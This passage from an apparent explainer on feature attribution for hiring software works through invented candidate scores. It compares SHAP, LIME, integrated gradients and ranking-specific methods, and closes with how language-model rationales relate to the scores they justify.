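Integrated gradients moves gradually from the baseline to the candidate and adds up the scorer's response along the way. For a baseline $x'$ and a candidate $x$, feature $i$ gets

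$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The fraction inside the integral is the slope of the score with respect to that feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, uses an example to show why the slope at the candidate alone is not enough. The function $1-e^{-5x}$ rises from 0 to 0.993 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, but its slope at $x=1$ is only 0.034. If $x$ were experience, that slope would make experience look almost irrelevant, even though it accounted for the entire score. Integrating the slope from 0 to 1 recovers the 0.993.

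For C, integrated gradients gives the same numbers as Shapley values with either baseline, because the scorer's only interaction is a product of two inputs. With a neural network, the two methods usually differ.

The methods also need different kinds of access:

| Method | What it needs from the scorer | Do the numbers add up to the score minus the baseline score? |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Scores for altered resumes | Not in general |
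| Kernel SHAP | Scores for altered resumes | Yes |
| Tree SHAP | The decision trees | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Slopes from inside the model | Yes, with enough steps along the path |

A customer could therefore run LIME or Kernel SHAP on a vendor's closed product if the vendor allows enough queries. Integrated gradients requires access to the model's internals and doesn't work on decision trees, because their scores change in steps rather than gradually.

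### What counts as a feature in a resume

A resume doesn't come divided into features, so someone has to choose them. If the features are words, the software masks or deletes some and scores what remains. If they are sections, it might remove the whole work history. If they are structured fields, like the two inputs of the invented scorer, it changes the numbers and leaves the text unchanged.

This choice affects what the recruiter sees. If a screen lists each of C's five matched skills separately, each gets +0.19 against the empty profile. They still add up to 0.95, but a display limited to the top three reasons would show the employers and only two of the skills. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions to words, groups of words and whole fields aren't comparable unless the software's makers state how one maps onto another.

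Attributions to single words are especially hard to interpret because a word's meaning depends on its neighbours. In "no experience with Java", the word "Java" might get a positive attribution. Sarpong and Commey regard attribution for large language models as largely an open problem. The same input can produce different outputs, computing slopes through a huge model takes a lot of computation, and it isn't clear whether the unit should be a word, a passage or the whole document. An explanation also has to specify which output it divides among the features. For Indeed's newer scorer, which averages over five possible grades, the expected grade and the probability of the top grade would have different attributions.

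### The baseline can reverse the sign

C's explanation is very different when the baseline is the pool average (the right-hand column of scores). C matches fewer required skills than average, so replacing the average profile's skills with C's lowers the score, by 0.44 if the skills are replaced before the employers and by 0.56 if they are replaced after. The Shapley value is -0.50 for skills and +0.96 for employers. These sum to +0.46, the difference between C's score and the average profile's 2.74.

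The attribution to C's skills has changed from positive to negative, and both results are correct. Which one applies depends on whether a recruiter wants to know why C scored 3.20 rather than zero or why C scored higher than a typical applicant. C's skills raised the score relative to zero. They lowered it relative to a typical applicant's, but C's employers raised it by more.

C's score would drop to 1.80 if C listed no skills, but a screen that shows only "skills -0.50" could seriously mislead readers by suggesting that C would do better to list fewer. The -0.50 also depends on who else applied. If another pool had the same average for employers but averaged only 0.4 on skills, C's skills would get an attribution of +0.25, even though C's resume and score were the same.

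The effect also occurs outside toy formulas. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which switching integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline to an average baseline could change the sign of most features' attributions for the same model and input.

### Correlated features and unrealistic resumes

To compute $v(T)$, the software has to fill in the features it has left out. The interventional approach takes their values at random from other candidates, regardless of the remaining features. The conditional approach uses only values that fit the features still present. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two approaches agree only if the features are independent of one another.

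In the invented pool, skills and employers are far from independent, because the candidates with more skills come from less similar employers. The average score of A, B and C is 2.66, and C scores 0.54 above it. The interventional approach divides this difference into -0.46 for skills and +1.00 for employers, while the conditional approach gives +0.27 to each. Only C has a skill share of 0.5, so knowing the skills is enough to identify C's employers. The conditional approach therefore credits skills with half of the 0.54, even though it was C's employers that raised the score.

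Suppose the scorer ignored skills and computed $2e$. The conditional approach would still credit C's skills with +0.30, which is wrong as an account of what the scorer used. Sarpong and Commey report that the current advice for structured data is to use interventional Tree SHAP by default. But the interventional version doesn't show when one feature is a proxy for another. If a scorer uses the applicant's college and doesn't take race as an input, the attribution will credit the college and show nothing for race. That is faithful to the calculation, but only a reader who already knows how strongly the college is associated with race will notice the proxy.

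Filling in features without regard to the others also produces unrealistic resumes, such as one with 20 years of experience and a degree from last year. With text, deleting a word can leave an incomplete phrase like "five years of experience in". The scorer wasn't trained on resumes like these, so its scores for them are extrapolations. An attribution based on those scores can describe how the scorer treats unrealistic resumes instead of real ones. The conditional approach avoids most of this, but it needs a second model of which resumes are realistic, and that model needs checking too. Sarpong and Commey also report that a developer can build a biased model whose attributions look harmless.

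### Interactions and sampling noise

C's score consists of 0.50 points for skills alone, 1.80 for similar employers alone, and 0.90 for the combination. Shapley values assign credit only to individual features, so they split the 0.90 equally, giving 0.95 to skills and 2.25 to employers. Removing either feature would lower the score by more than its Shapley value. C would lose 1.40 points without the skills and 2.70 without the similar employers. A bar chart of the two values also can't show that skills are worth more to applicants from similar employers, which is arguably the most important thing to know about this scorer.

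Random sampling adds error that rerunning the method can reveal. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* warns that small changes in LIME's sampling can produce different explanations for the same patient, and the same would apply to an applicant. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME as parts of a fairness check and found SHAP more stable. But Kernel SHAP also samples, so a vendor that uses it should run it more than once and report how much the attributions vary. Fixing the random seed makes every run identical but doesn't make the attributions more accurate.

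### The Twente comparison

Tran's (2023) master's thesis at the University of Twente, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Job Recommendation Systems*, tested LIME and Kernel SHAP against models with built-in explanations. The task was ranking jobs for job seekers, not candidates for recruiters, but the inputs are similar: job descriptions, past job titles, education, experience and location.

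The data came from the job site CareerBuilder in 2012 and recorded only which jobs people applied for. Tran therefore paired each user's applications with an equal number of random jobs that the user hadn't applied for, and trained 17 models to tell the two apart. The training set had 563,889 user-job pairs, and the test set had 15,736.

The interpretable model was an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). It adds up one learned curve per feature and a limited number of terms for pairs of features:

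$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

The function $g$ on the left only converts the predicted outcome to a suitable scale. The invented scorer has the same form, so an EBM-style display for C would show all three parts (0.50, 1.80 and 0.90), and nothing would need to be divided up.

With all the inputs, the EBM classified about 90% of the test pairs correctly, matching the far larger factorization machines, which learn from patterns in who applied where. That supports Rudin's argument that an interpretable model can often replace an opaque one. But the EBMs recommended at most half of the jobs that the factorization machines recommended, so showing an EBM's explanations next to a factorization machine's list would explain the wrong ranking.

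Tran measured the faithfulness of LIME and Kernel SHAP by taking up to 20 features that mattered in each model's own explanation and counting how many appeared in each method's top 20. Kernel SHAP recovered more of them than LIME for logistic regression and decision trees. The methods tied for the EBMs and for XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees.

The tie means little for the EBMs. They had only 3, 11 and 14 features, so neither method's top-20 list could miss one. The measure also ignores order and sign, and it compares the features that are important in a model overall with those that were important in a sample of 20 applications.

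#### One application, two opposite explanations

In one case from the thesis, an EBM gave a 54% probability that a user would apply for a job as a group counsellor at a summer camp. Kernel SHAP listed the topic of the job's requirements among the three strongest reasons for that prediction, while LIME listed it as the strongest reason against. In the EBM's own explanation, the topic had little effect by itself and mattered mainly in combination with the user's seniority. Neither LIME nor Kernel SHAP can show the effect of such a combination.

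The same thing happened with the word "technical" when logistic regression recommended a technical support specialist job to a user who had worked on a help desk. Kernel SHAP counted the word against the recommendation, while LIME counted it in favour. Kernel SHAP also counted words such as "plus" and "high" in favour, which would puzzle most job seekers. Logistic regression is a weighted sum, so its coefficient for "technical" would show directly whether the word raises or lowers the prediction.

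Tran also found that the explanations' predictions were consistent with the models' when the sample had 500 altered copies, but that the predicted labels differed when it had 100. Even in Tran's worked example for the help-desk user, the explainers' label differed from the model's for two of the nine jobs listed, both with probabilities just under 50%.

#### Attributions to features that hide the text

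Before training, Tran's software converted each text to numbers, and for some models it assigned each text one of 20 topics. An attribution to one of these topics can be accurate about the model without showing what happened to the text. For one sales job, the EBM counted the topic of the requirements section in favour of the recommendation, but that section listed no requirements and told applicants to call a phone number and ask for Andre.

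The help-desk user's work history went into topic 0, apparently because it shared no words with any topic. A more standard assignment method put it in topic 13. An explanation crediting "work history" would look sensible to the user in either case, but the topic 0 assignment reflected almost nothing in the work history itself.

Resume scorers have the same problem whenever a parser or skill extractor processes the resume first. If the extractor misses one of C's skills, an attribution to $k$ will faithfully explain a score computed from the wrong value of $k$. For example, JobMatchAI's strict extractor missed many skills, and no attribution to the list it produced could have revealed them.

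Tran's attributions did expose a weakness in the models. Most of them relied heavily on whether the job was in the user's state. Tran's explanation is that the data is almost entirely American, but a better one may be that the thesis used invented applications to random jobs as its negative examples. People tend to apply near home, and random jobs are usually elsewhere, so a model can tell many real applications from invented ones by location alone.

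The study has limits besides its small sample. The LIME and SHAP software couldn't handle the number of features in the factorization machines, so the most opaque models went unexplained. Tran also had no outside users judge the explanations.

Pendyala, Thakur and Agarwal (2025), in *Explainable Use of Foundation Models for Job Hiring*, had nine mostly small language models, including Llama 3 and Mistral-7b, predict hiring outcomes from applicants' submissions. They conclude from post-hoc attributions and prompting that the decisions depend largely on knowledge the models acquired in pre-training. If so, an attribution to the resume's contents is incomplete, because it can show that a college's name raised the score but not what the model had learned about the college.

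### How often the methods disagree

Tran's conflicting explanations are an example of the disagreement problem, which Krishna, Han and colleagues describe in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

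The interviewees paid little attention to the exact numbers, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. They cared whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order and the direction of their effects. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common.

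Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, across different types of model. Sarpong and Commey summarise the results as a median rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Krishna and colleagues also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. An employer with two conflicting explanations of a rejection could choose just as arbitrarily, and would have a motive to pick the one that looks better.

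*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found a similar pattern in credit scoring. In importance rankings over 100 cases, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them noticeably differently (a rank correlation of 0.43, which is not statistically significant with only eight features). LIME's top feature, home ownership, was eleventh for SHAP. The top five features accounted for only 67.4% of the total attribution, so a screen showing five reasons would omit about a third of it.

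### What the impossibility results prove

Applicants care most about what would raise their score, and even a perfectly computed attribution can fail to show them that. Suppose the firm subtracts $8ek(k-0.5)$ from the invented scorer. This term is zero when $e$ is 0 and when $k$ is 0 or 0.5, so all four scores in the empty-profile column stay the same, and C's skills still get +0.95. A sixth matched skill would raise C's score from 3.20 to 3.48 under the original scorer but lower it to 3.05 under the new one. The attribution is correct for both scorers, so C can't use it to decide whether to learn another skill.

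Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved a general result of this kind. It applies to attribution methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the score minus the baseline score.
- **Linearity:** if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The theorem also assumes that the baseline isn't right next to the candidate, and that the type of model is flexible enough to behave in many different ways near the candidate while staying the same elsewhere, as neural networks are. Under these conditions, inferring from the attributions how the model responds to small changes can do no better than random guessing.

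The theorem doesn't apply to scorers that are plain weighted sums. Their slopes are the same everywhere, so an attribution measured from the baseline also describes how the score changes near the candidate. LIME isn't complete in general, so the proof doesn't cover it either, though LIME has other problems. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no method can have all of a short list of desirable properties, and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable. This is a loose description of what Bilodeau and colleagues proved, which concerns what a user can infer from certain methods.

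*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly, which it argues can work better than elaborate attribution methods. For C, this means adding a sixth skill to the resume and scoring it again.

Two other results concern correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributing a score to each feature separately fails even on very simple functions that depend on one group of correlated features, and proposes attributing scores to groups instead. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, claim that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that one is nearly a fixed multiple of another. Years of experience and years since graduation are close to collinear in many resumes.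 A model could rely on either with much the same results, so which one ranks first in the explanation is, in their words, "a coin flip". They checked their proofs by computer, which guards against logical errors but can't establish that real hiring data meets the assumptions. They suggest averaging SHAP values over many models to get a steadier ranking, but an employer that uses only one of those models would then get an explanation of the average.

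### What defenders of attribution reply

Sarpong and Commey argue that the baseline is part of the question, so an attribution should change when the baseline does. In their view, the mistake is to leave the baseline unstated or to present one result as the only possible answer. This argument is convincing for C, whose skills helped or hurt the score depending on the comparison.

They treat most disagreement between methods the same way. Before concluding that two methods conflict, one should check that they explain the same output, divide the input into the same features, use the same baseline and the same rule for absent features, and have taken enough samples. By that standard, many published disagreements are between methods that measure different things. Tran's LIME and SHAP results might be an example, since LIME's coefficients describe the score's behaviour near the input, while Shapley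 values describe its difference from a baseline. A recruiter who sees only one of them, under the heading "why this score", cannot tell which of these it describes.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that explanation methods agree more about it, and developers can choose how much agreement they want. This may make the model easier to explain, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, so the explanations still need testing, and the metrics for testing them can also disagree.

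Sarpong and Commey end with a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attributions. It includes the model's exact output, the definition of a feature, the baseline, the treatment of absent features, the number of samples, and at least one test each of faithfulness and stability. They wrote it for research papers, but most of it would fit in a vendor's documentation. The baseline is the most useful item to show on the recruiter's screen, and it adds only a few words. "Skills -0.50 compared with the average applicant" is much harder to misread than "skills -0.50".

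## Feature attributions for the order of candidates

An attribution can explain every candidate's score correctly and still not explain why the candidates rank in that order. Suppose A, B and C had all worked for employers so similar to the hiring firm that each had an $e$ of 0.9. With an empty profile as the baseline, their Shapley values would be:

| Candidate | Skills | Past employers | Score | Rank |
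|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.71 | +2.61 | 4.32 | 1 |
| B | +1.33 | +2.43 | 3.76 | 2 |
| C | +0.95 | +2.25 | 3.20 | 3 |

Past employers would contribute most to every score, but only skills would decide the order, because employer similarity would be the same for all three candidates. Using the pool average as the baseline would help, since past employers would then get an attribution of zero for everyone. But that attribution would still explain differences in score, and a higher score doesn't always improve a candidate's rank.

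Even a published formula can mislead people about what determines the order of candidates. *ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) ranks eight invented college applicants with a formula that gives grades and test scores a weight of 0.4 each and an essay 0.2. Ranking them by the essay alone produces the same top four in the same order. For six of the eight, grades and test scores add up to exactly 3.6 points, so only the essay, which has the smallest weight, separates them. An employer that sets its own weights, as in Workday's rating template, could have the same problem.

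### Explaining a score, a pair or a list

*RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) distinguishes explanations by how much of the ranking they cover. A pointwise explanation accounts for one candidate's score, a pairwise explanation for one candidate ranking above another, and a listwise explanation for the order of the whole list or part of it, such as the top five.

Researchers use the same words for the rankers themselves. *JointRank* (2025) defines a pointwise ranker as one that scores each item separately, a pairwise ranker as one that compares two items, and a listwise ranker as one that orders a whole set at once. The invented scorer is pointwise, so a new applicant can't move A ahead of B, as one could with a listwise ranker. The last step of Indeed's system compares the remaining candidates as a list, so a new applicant could in principle change the order of the others there.

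*A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) proposes that a pairwise attribution should depend only on the two items being compared. That works for a pointwise scorer. For a listwise ranker, the rule would omit part of what determines the order, because the other candidates can affect which of the two comes first.

### Why C ranks above A

C leads A by 1.16 points. To explain the lead, use A as the baseline and replace A's features with C's:

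| Features taken from C | Score, rest from A |
|---|---|
| None | 2.04 |
| Skills only | 1.40 |
| Employers only | 4.32 |
| Both | 3.20 |

C's skills lower the score by 0.64 if they are added first and by 1.12 if they are added after the employers, so their Shapley value is the average, -0.88. C's employers raise the score by 2.28 if they are added first and by 1.80 if they are added after the skills, so their Shapley value is +2.04. The two values add up to 1.16. In this comparison with A, C loses 0.88 points for having fewer of the required skills and gains 2.04 for having more similar employers.

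Subtracting A's score explanation from C's gives a different result from comparing the two candidates directly. Against the empty profile, A's Shapley values are +1.17 for skills and +0.87 for employers, and C's are +0.95 and +2.25. The differences are -0.22 and +1.38, which also add up to 1.16, but C's disadvantage in skills is only a quarter as large as in the direct comparison. Neither result is wrong, but only the direct comparison uses A as the baseline, which is closer to what a recruiter means by "why C and not A?"

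Subtraction can fail for some rankers. *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (2022) points out that it is correct only when the data are rankable, meaning that the preferences fit a single order, and argues that they seldom are in practice. A language model that compares resumes two at a time might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of individual scores can reproduce that cycle, so an explanation has to attribute the comparisons themselves.

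One could also convert the contributions to shares. *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* requires pairwise shares to be nonnegative and add up to one, so that opposing factors don't cancel out. For C and A, that would give skills about 30% of the total influence and employers 70%. The shares show that the comparison was contested, but a screen would also have to show which candidate each factor favoured. Otherwise a recruiter might think skills made up 30% of the case for C.

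### What put the whole list in order

A listwise attribution needs a single number for how similar two orders are. A common choice is Kendall's tau, which checks every pair of candidates:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A rank correlation is +1 for identical orders and -1 for reversed ones. An attribution method can keep some features, set the others to the pool average for every candidate, rank the candidates again, and use the correlation to compare the new order with the original.

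| Features kept | A | B | C | New order | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.74 | 2.74 | 2.74 | All tied | 0 |
| Skills only | 3.18 | 2.74 | 2.30 | A, B, C | -1 |
| Employers only | 1.72 | 2.74 | 3.76 | C, B, A | +1 |
| Both | 2.04 | 2.74 | 3.20 | C, B, A | +1 |

Adding skills first takes tau from 0 to -1, and adding them after the employers leaves it at +1. The Shapley value of skills is the average of these two changes, -0.5. Adding employers raises tau by 1 if they come first and by 2 if they come second, so their Shapley value is +1.5. The two values sum to +1, the difference in tau between a complete tie and the actual order.

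The -0.5 means that these candidates' differences in skills favor the opposite order, but their differences in employers outweigh this. It doesn't mean that skills lower anyone's score.

### Rank-LIME, RankingSHAP and RankSHAP

Most work on explaining rankings comes from web search, where a query takes the place of the job description and documents take the place of resumes. *Rank-LIME* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) adapts LIME to this setting. It changes how often words occur in the query and documents, has the ranker reorder the altered documents, and fits a weighted sum of words to match the new rankings as closely as possible. To keep the altered texts realistic, it bases the changes on how words vary together in 1,000 training documents.

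The fitting requires an error measure that changes smoothly, but Kendall's tau jumps whenever two documents swap places. Rank-LIME therefore uses smooth substitutes. The best in its tests approximates NDCG, a standard measure of search quality that gives more weight to the top of the list. With $rel_j$ as the relevance of the document in position $j$:

$$DCG = \sum_j \frac{rel_j}{\log_2(j+1)}$$

NDCG is this sum divided by its value for the best possible order.

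Chowdhury and colleagues tested Rank-LIME on 50 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of Bing searches, and explained the ranking of the top ten passages for each. They rebuilt each ranking from the eight most important words in its explanation and compared the result with the original. The average tau was 0.61 for BM25, a classic keyword formula, but 0.47 and 0.48 for rankers based on the neural networks BERT and T5. The best competing method got 0.56, 0.42 and 0.41. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.47 means that about a quarter of the pairs of passages are in the wrong order in the rebuilt ranking.

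#### RankingSHAP and its invented job applicants

RankingSHAP works much like the tau calculation above. It hides the same features in every candidate by replacing them with values from a background sample instead of an average, and measures the change in order with Kendall's tau. Heuss and colleagues tried it on an invented talent search with lists of three or four candidates. Their scorer adds up skills, experience and grades. It multiplies the total by 0.1 if the candidate doesn't meet the job's requirements, and by 0.7 if the candidate attended a university it is biased against. Graduates of one favoured university are exempt from the requirements.

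In one list, all the candidates met the requirements, so the requirements couldn't affect the order. RankingSHAP gave them a value close to zero, while pointwise SHAP still scored them as important. Pointwise SHAP's error comes partly from its baseline, a background sample of random candidates, many of whom would not have met the requirements. If the sample had contained only the candidates in the list, pointwise SHAP would also have given the requirements a value of zero.

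In another list, one candidate had the highest combined score for skills, experience and grades, about 2.27, but the bias cut it to 1.59 and put the candidate third. Of the three methods tested, only RankingSHAP gave the university more importance than it had in an ordinary list. This can alert an auditor to a possible problem, but it doesn't identify who lost out. Heuss and colleagues suggest following up an unusual listwise result with pointwise explanations of individual candidates.

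RankingSHAP and pointwise SHAP were also compared on two web-search benchmarks, MQ2008 and MSLR-10k, whose documents have 46 and 136 numerical features. For the three most important features, RankingSHAP's importance ranking was off by an average of 0.1 places on MQ2008 and 0.7 on MSLR-10k. Pointwise SHAP, averaged over the top five documents, was off by 2.7 and 24.1. The "true" importance in this test was a more heavily sampled tau-based Shapley value. The test therefore shows that RankingSHAP estimates its own target well and that pointwise SHAP estimates it poorly, but not whether that target is the right one.

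#### RankSHAP and the argument about axioms

*RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) removes a word from the query and all the documents at once, and uses NDCG as the value. The relevance scores for NDCG come from human judges or, if there are none, from the ranker. The paper tests 250 queries each from MS MARCO and Robust04, a news collection. On MS MARCO with a BERT ranker, rebuilding the top ten from RankSHAP's explanation gave a tau of 0.59, compared with 0.45 for RankingSHAP and 0.41 for Rank-LIME. For the top 100, RankSHAP's tau fell to 0.39.

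Thirty people also put five passages in order with the help of an explanation. The average tau was 0.56 with RankSHAP, 0.52 with RankingSHAP, and 0.23 with random explanations. The paper's text reports a 19.1% gain over the strongest alternative, but that figure matches the gain over Rank-LIME. The gain over RankingSHAP is about 8%.

The size of an attribution depends on the choice of measure. With the invented scores as relevance, NDCG is 1 for the original order and still 0.90 for the reversed order. If NDCG is averaged over all possible orders of tied candidates, the Shapley values become about -0.03 for skills and +0.07 for employers. The signs match those computed with tau, but a recruiter who saw these values without an explanation of the scale might conclude that neither factor affected the ranking much.

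The RankSHAP paper claims that RankingSHAP breaks the basic rules of Shapley values, including the rule that contributions must add up to the total. Heuss and colleagues reply, in effect, that RankingSHAP applies ordinary SHAP to a single number and so keeps all of SHAP's properties. They seem to be right about the method as they describe it, and the contributions in the worked example add up exactly. The critique addresses a different procedure, one that fits a second ranking and measures the tau between it and the ranker's own.

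Reproducing the order of candidates is also a weaker test than it looks. Weights of -0.5 on skills and 1.5 on employer similarity give totals of 0.00 for A, 0.55 for B and 1.10 for C, which matches the order with a tau of 1. But anyone who used these weights would predict that learning a skill lowers a candidate's score.

### What carries over to resumes

None of the three papers tested its method on real resumes. The basic technique should transfer to resume rankers, since it only requires changing the inputs and seeing the new order. Neural search rankers also resemble those in hiring software, and the MQ2008 and MSLR-10k datasets are reasonably close to the inputs of a product like Eightfold's, which combines hundreds of numerical features.

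The measures are harder to transfer to resume ranking. Search researchers have judges who label pages as relevant, but an employer usually has only its past decisions. If the resume scorer supplies the relevance values, its order is ideal by definition, so NDCG can't measure whether the order is good. The length of the list also matters. Ul Haq and colleagues used pools of 41 to 65 resumes, which fall between the top 20 and the top 100, where RankSHAP's explanations recovered noticeably less of the order than for the top ten.

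A search user rarely needs to know why one page came ninth, but every applicant has an interest in their own position. Pliatsika and colleagues therefore argue that RankSHAP and RankingSHAP don't suit hiring, because both change a feature for all the candidates at once. That is a little too strong, since Heuss and colleagues, who proposed RankingSHAP, allow the outcome being explained to be one item's position. But hiding a feature for everyone still doesn't show what would happen if it changed for only one person.

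### One candidate's position

ShaRP changes only the candidate whose rank is being explained. It replaces some of that person's features with values from others in the pool, ranks everyone again, and calculates Shapley values for the change in position. For C, the replacements come from A or B. With ties counted as shared places, C would come second on average if all of C's features were replaced. C's employers then account for a gain of 1.25 places and C's skills for a loss of 0.25, which together move C from second to first. If the features are hidden for all three candidates, the gain is 1.5 places and the loss is 0.5.

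Pliatsika and colleagues applied the method to a ranking of 189 American computer science departments by research output. Texas A&M ranked 34th. Its interdisciplinary research contributed most to its score, but its systems research contributed most to its rank, because extra points improve a department's rank only if they move it past another department. Theory research lowered its score compared with the average but slightly improved its rank.

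ShaRP also has a pairwise version, which uses the other candidate as the baseline and rank as the outcome. It attributes Georgia Tech's place just above Stanford to Georgia Tech's strength in systems, the only one of the four research areas in which it led. The contributions add up to half the difference in rank, so they are on a different scale from the 1.16-point explanation of C and A.

Their test on applicants to a moving company is a closer parallel to hiring. The inputs were sex, race and weight-lifting ability. With one learned ranker, race moved many applicants up by about 400 places in a list of 2,000, and it remained influential after the data were adjusted in a way meant to remove bias. Employers can understand an effect measured in places more easily than one measured in points, particularly when many candidates have almost the same score.

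Some early evidence suggests that people find rank explanations clearer. In a study with 13 academics, those who saw rank explanations correctly answered 73% of the questions about the department ranking, compared with 67% for those who saw score explanations. With six or seven people in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

Computing time grows quickly with the number of features. An exact rank explanation took 0.02 seconds for a department with five features, but over half an hour for one person in a dataset of 3,546 people with ten features. Sampling and reusing earlier results cut the longer time to about nine seconds with almost no loss of accuracy. If a language model did the scoring, every altered resume would add another call to the model.

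An applicant might instead want to challenge the employer's weights. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (Standke, Tziavelis and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much each weight contributes to an order. In its example, four records have two columns of numbers, and each column can have a weight of 1 or 2. The fourth record comes last when both weights are 1, but would come first if the second weight were 2 and the first stayed at 1. The two weights contribute equally to the whole list's order (0.75 each), but for the fourth record's position, the first weight contributes +0.375 and the second -1.125. An explanation of the whole list would not show how much the choice of the second weight hurt the fourth record.

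### Ties, rounded grades and cut-offs

Ties affect even the small calculation with Kendall's tau, which treated three equal scores as a tau of 0. Software has to put the candidates in some order, and Standke and colleagues break ties by position in the table. If the table lists A, B and C alphabetically, hiding both features gives a tau of -1, and the Shapley values become 0 for skills and +2 for employers. If the table lists C first and A last, the Shapley values become -1 for skills and +1 for employers, although the candidates' scores are the same.

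Pliatsika and colleagues give the example of Dia, a college applicant in third place who improves her essay and gains 0.2 points. This ties her with the two applicants above her, and she stays third only because of the tie rule. A faithful explanation of her rank would therefore have to mention that rule.

Rounding creates many more ties. On a scale with half-point steps, B's 2.74 becomes 2.5, just short of the 2.75 needed for a 3.0. One more matched skill would raise B's raw score by 0.22 to 2.96 and the grade to 3.0, the same as C's. If the software lists equal grades by application date, the date would decide who comes first, and no attribution to skills or employers could explain the order. A vendor should therefore calculate attributions for the output that determines the order on the screen, whether that is the raw score or the grade.

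A rank works like a coarse grade whose boundaries depend on the other candidates. This is what happens to C when C matches fewer of the ten required skills:

| Skills C matches | C's score | C's rank |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.20 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.92 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.08 | 2 |
| 0 | 1.80 | 3 |

If the recruiter reads only the top two resumes, C needs just one of the five skills to get read. The other four raise the score without affecting whether C gets read. C still needs that one skill, even though C's skills have a negative attribution in the comparison with A and in the listwise calculation.

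For a rejected applicant, the most useful comparison is often with the last person above the cut-off, here B. With B as the baseline, A's skills add 0.38 points and A's employers subtract 1.08, which leaves A 0.70 behind. Matching every skill would not close that gap. This comparison answers "why wasn't my resume read?" fairly completely, but giving it to A would also disclose something about B.

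Exact attributions can be harder to compute for cut-offs than for positions. Standke and colleagues prove this for weighted sums with modest whole numbers, if the number of weights can grow without limit. The difficulty disappears with the handful of weights in a typical rating form, and sampling gives good estimates in any case. Randomness in the scorer is a bigger practical problem. If repeated runs put different people in the top five, as Ul Haq and colleagues found, a change attributed to a feature after a single run may be only noise.

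### When the pool changes

Suppose a fourth applicant, D, matches every required skill ($k = 1.0$) and comes from similar employers ($e = 0.8$). D scores 4.20 and ranks first, followed by C, B and A as before. Ranking by skills alone gives D, A, B, C, which agrees with the real order on three of the six pairs, for a tau of 0. Ranking by employers alone gives C, D, B, A, for a tau of 0.67. The Shapley value of skills rises from -0.5 to +0.17, and that of employers falls from +1.5 to +0.83.

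Candidates A, B and C have not changed, and neither has their relative order. But if D applied on Tuesday, Monday's explanation would show skills working against the order, and the one after D applied would show skills supporting it. Both explanations would be faithful to the list at the time, so a listwise attribution should include the date and the number of candidates. The explanation of why C ranks above A stays the same because the invented scorer is pointwise.

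Suppose the parser had garbled D's work authorisation and an early filter had removed D. The recruiter would see C in first place with the original attributions, -0.5 and +1.5. These would be correct for the three candidates who reached the ranking stage, but would not show that C was first only because D was missing.

A filter can also make its own criterion look irrelevant. If it removes everyone without a nursing licence, all the remaining candidates have one, so a listwise attribution gives the licence zero, even though the licence requirement may have eliminated most of the applicants. RankingSHAP likewise gave zero to job requirements that every candidate met. To explain the final list, the vendor would have to alter the original applications and rerun the whole process, from parsing and filters to any later reordering, with the eliminated applicants included.

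## Reasons written by language models

A written rationale is text that a language model generates to justify a score, such as "C has relevant experience and meets half of the required skills." It can weigh strengths against weaknesses in a recruiter's vocabulary, so it tends to convince people more than a bar chart does. But a language model can write a reasonable paragraph in support of almost any score. Whether the paragraph reflects what drove the score depends on when the model writes it and what information it has then.

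### Four ways to produce a rationale

Many systems have the model reason in writing before it gives a score, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. A language model produces text in small pieces, each of which depends on everything before it, so the reasoning becomes part of the input to the score. The reasoning can therefore change the score, but it may not, because the resume is also in the input and the model may already be likely to give a certain score when it starts writing.

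If the model gives the score first and the reasons afterwards, the reasons can't have influenced the score. But while writing the reasons, the model has the score in its input and can reuse some of its internal calculations from the scoring step. It could in principle draw on those calculations to report what drove the score, but it could just as easily write the reasons that usually accompany such a score.

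A language model separate from the scorer has less information because it has no access to the scorer's calculations. It reads the resume, the job description and sometimes the score, then infers a plausible reason. Any connection between that reason and the score comes from the two models' shared inputs or similar training.

In the remaining arrangement, software computes the factors in the score and a language model only turns them into sentences, as in JobMatchAI. If those factors actually produced the score, the main risk is that the text omits or distorts one. If a vendor instead supplies a list of matched skills that the scorer never used, the explanation will be unfaithful even if it describes the list accurately.

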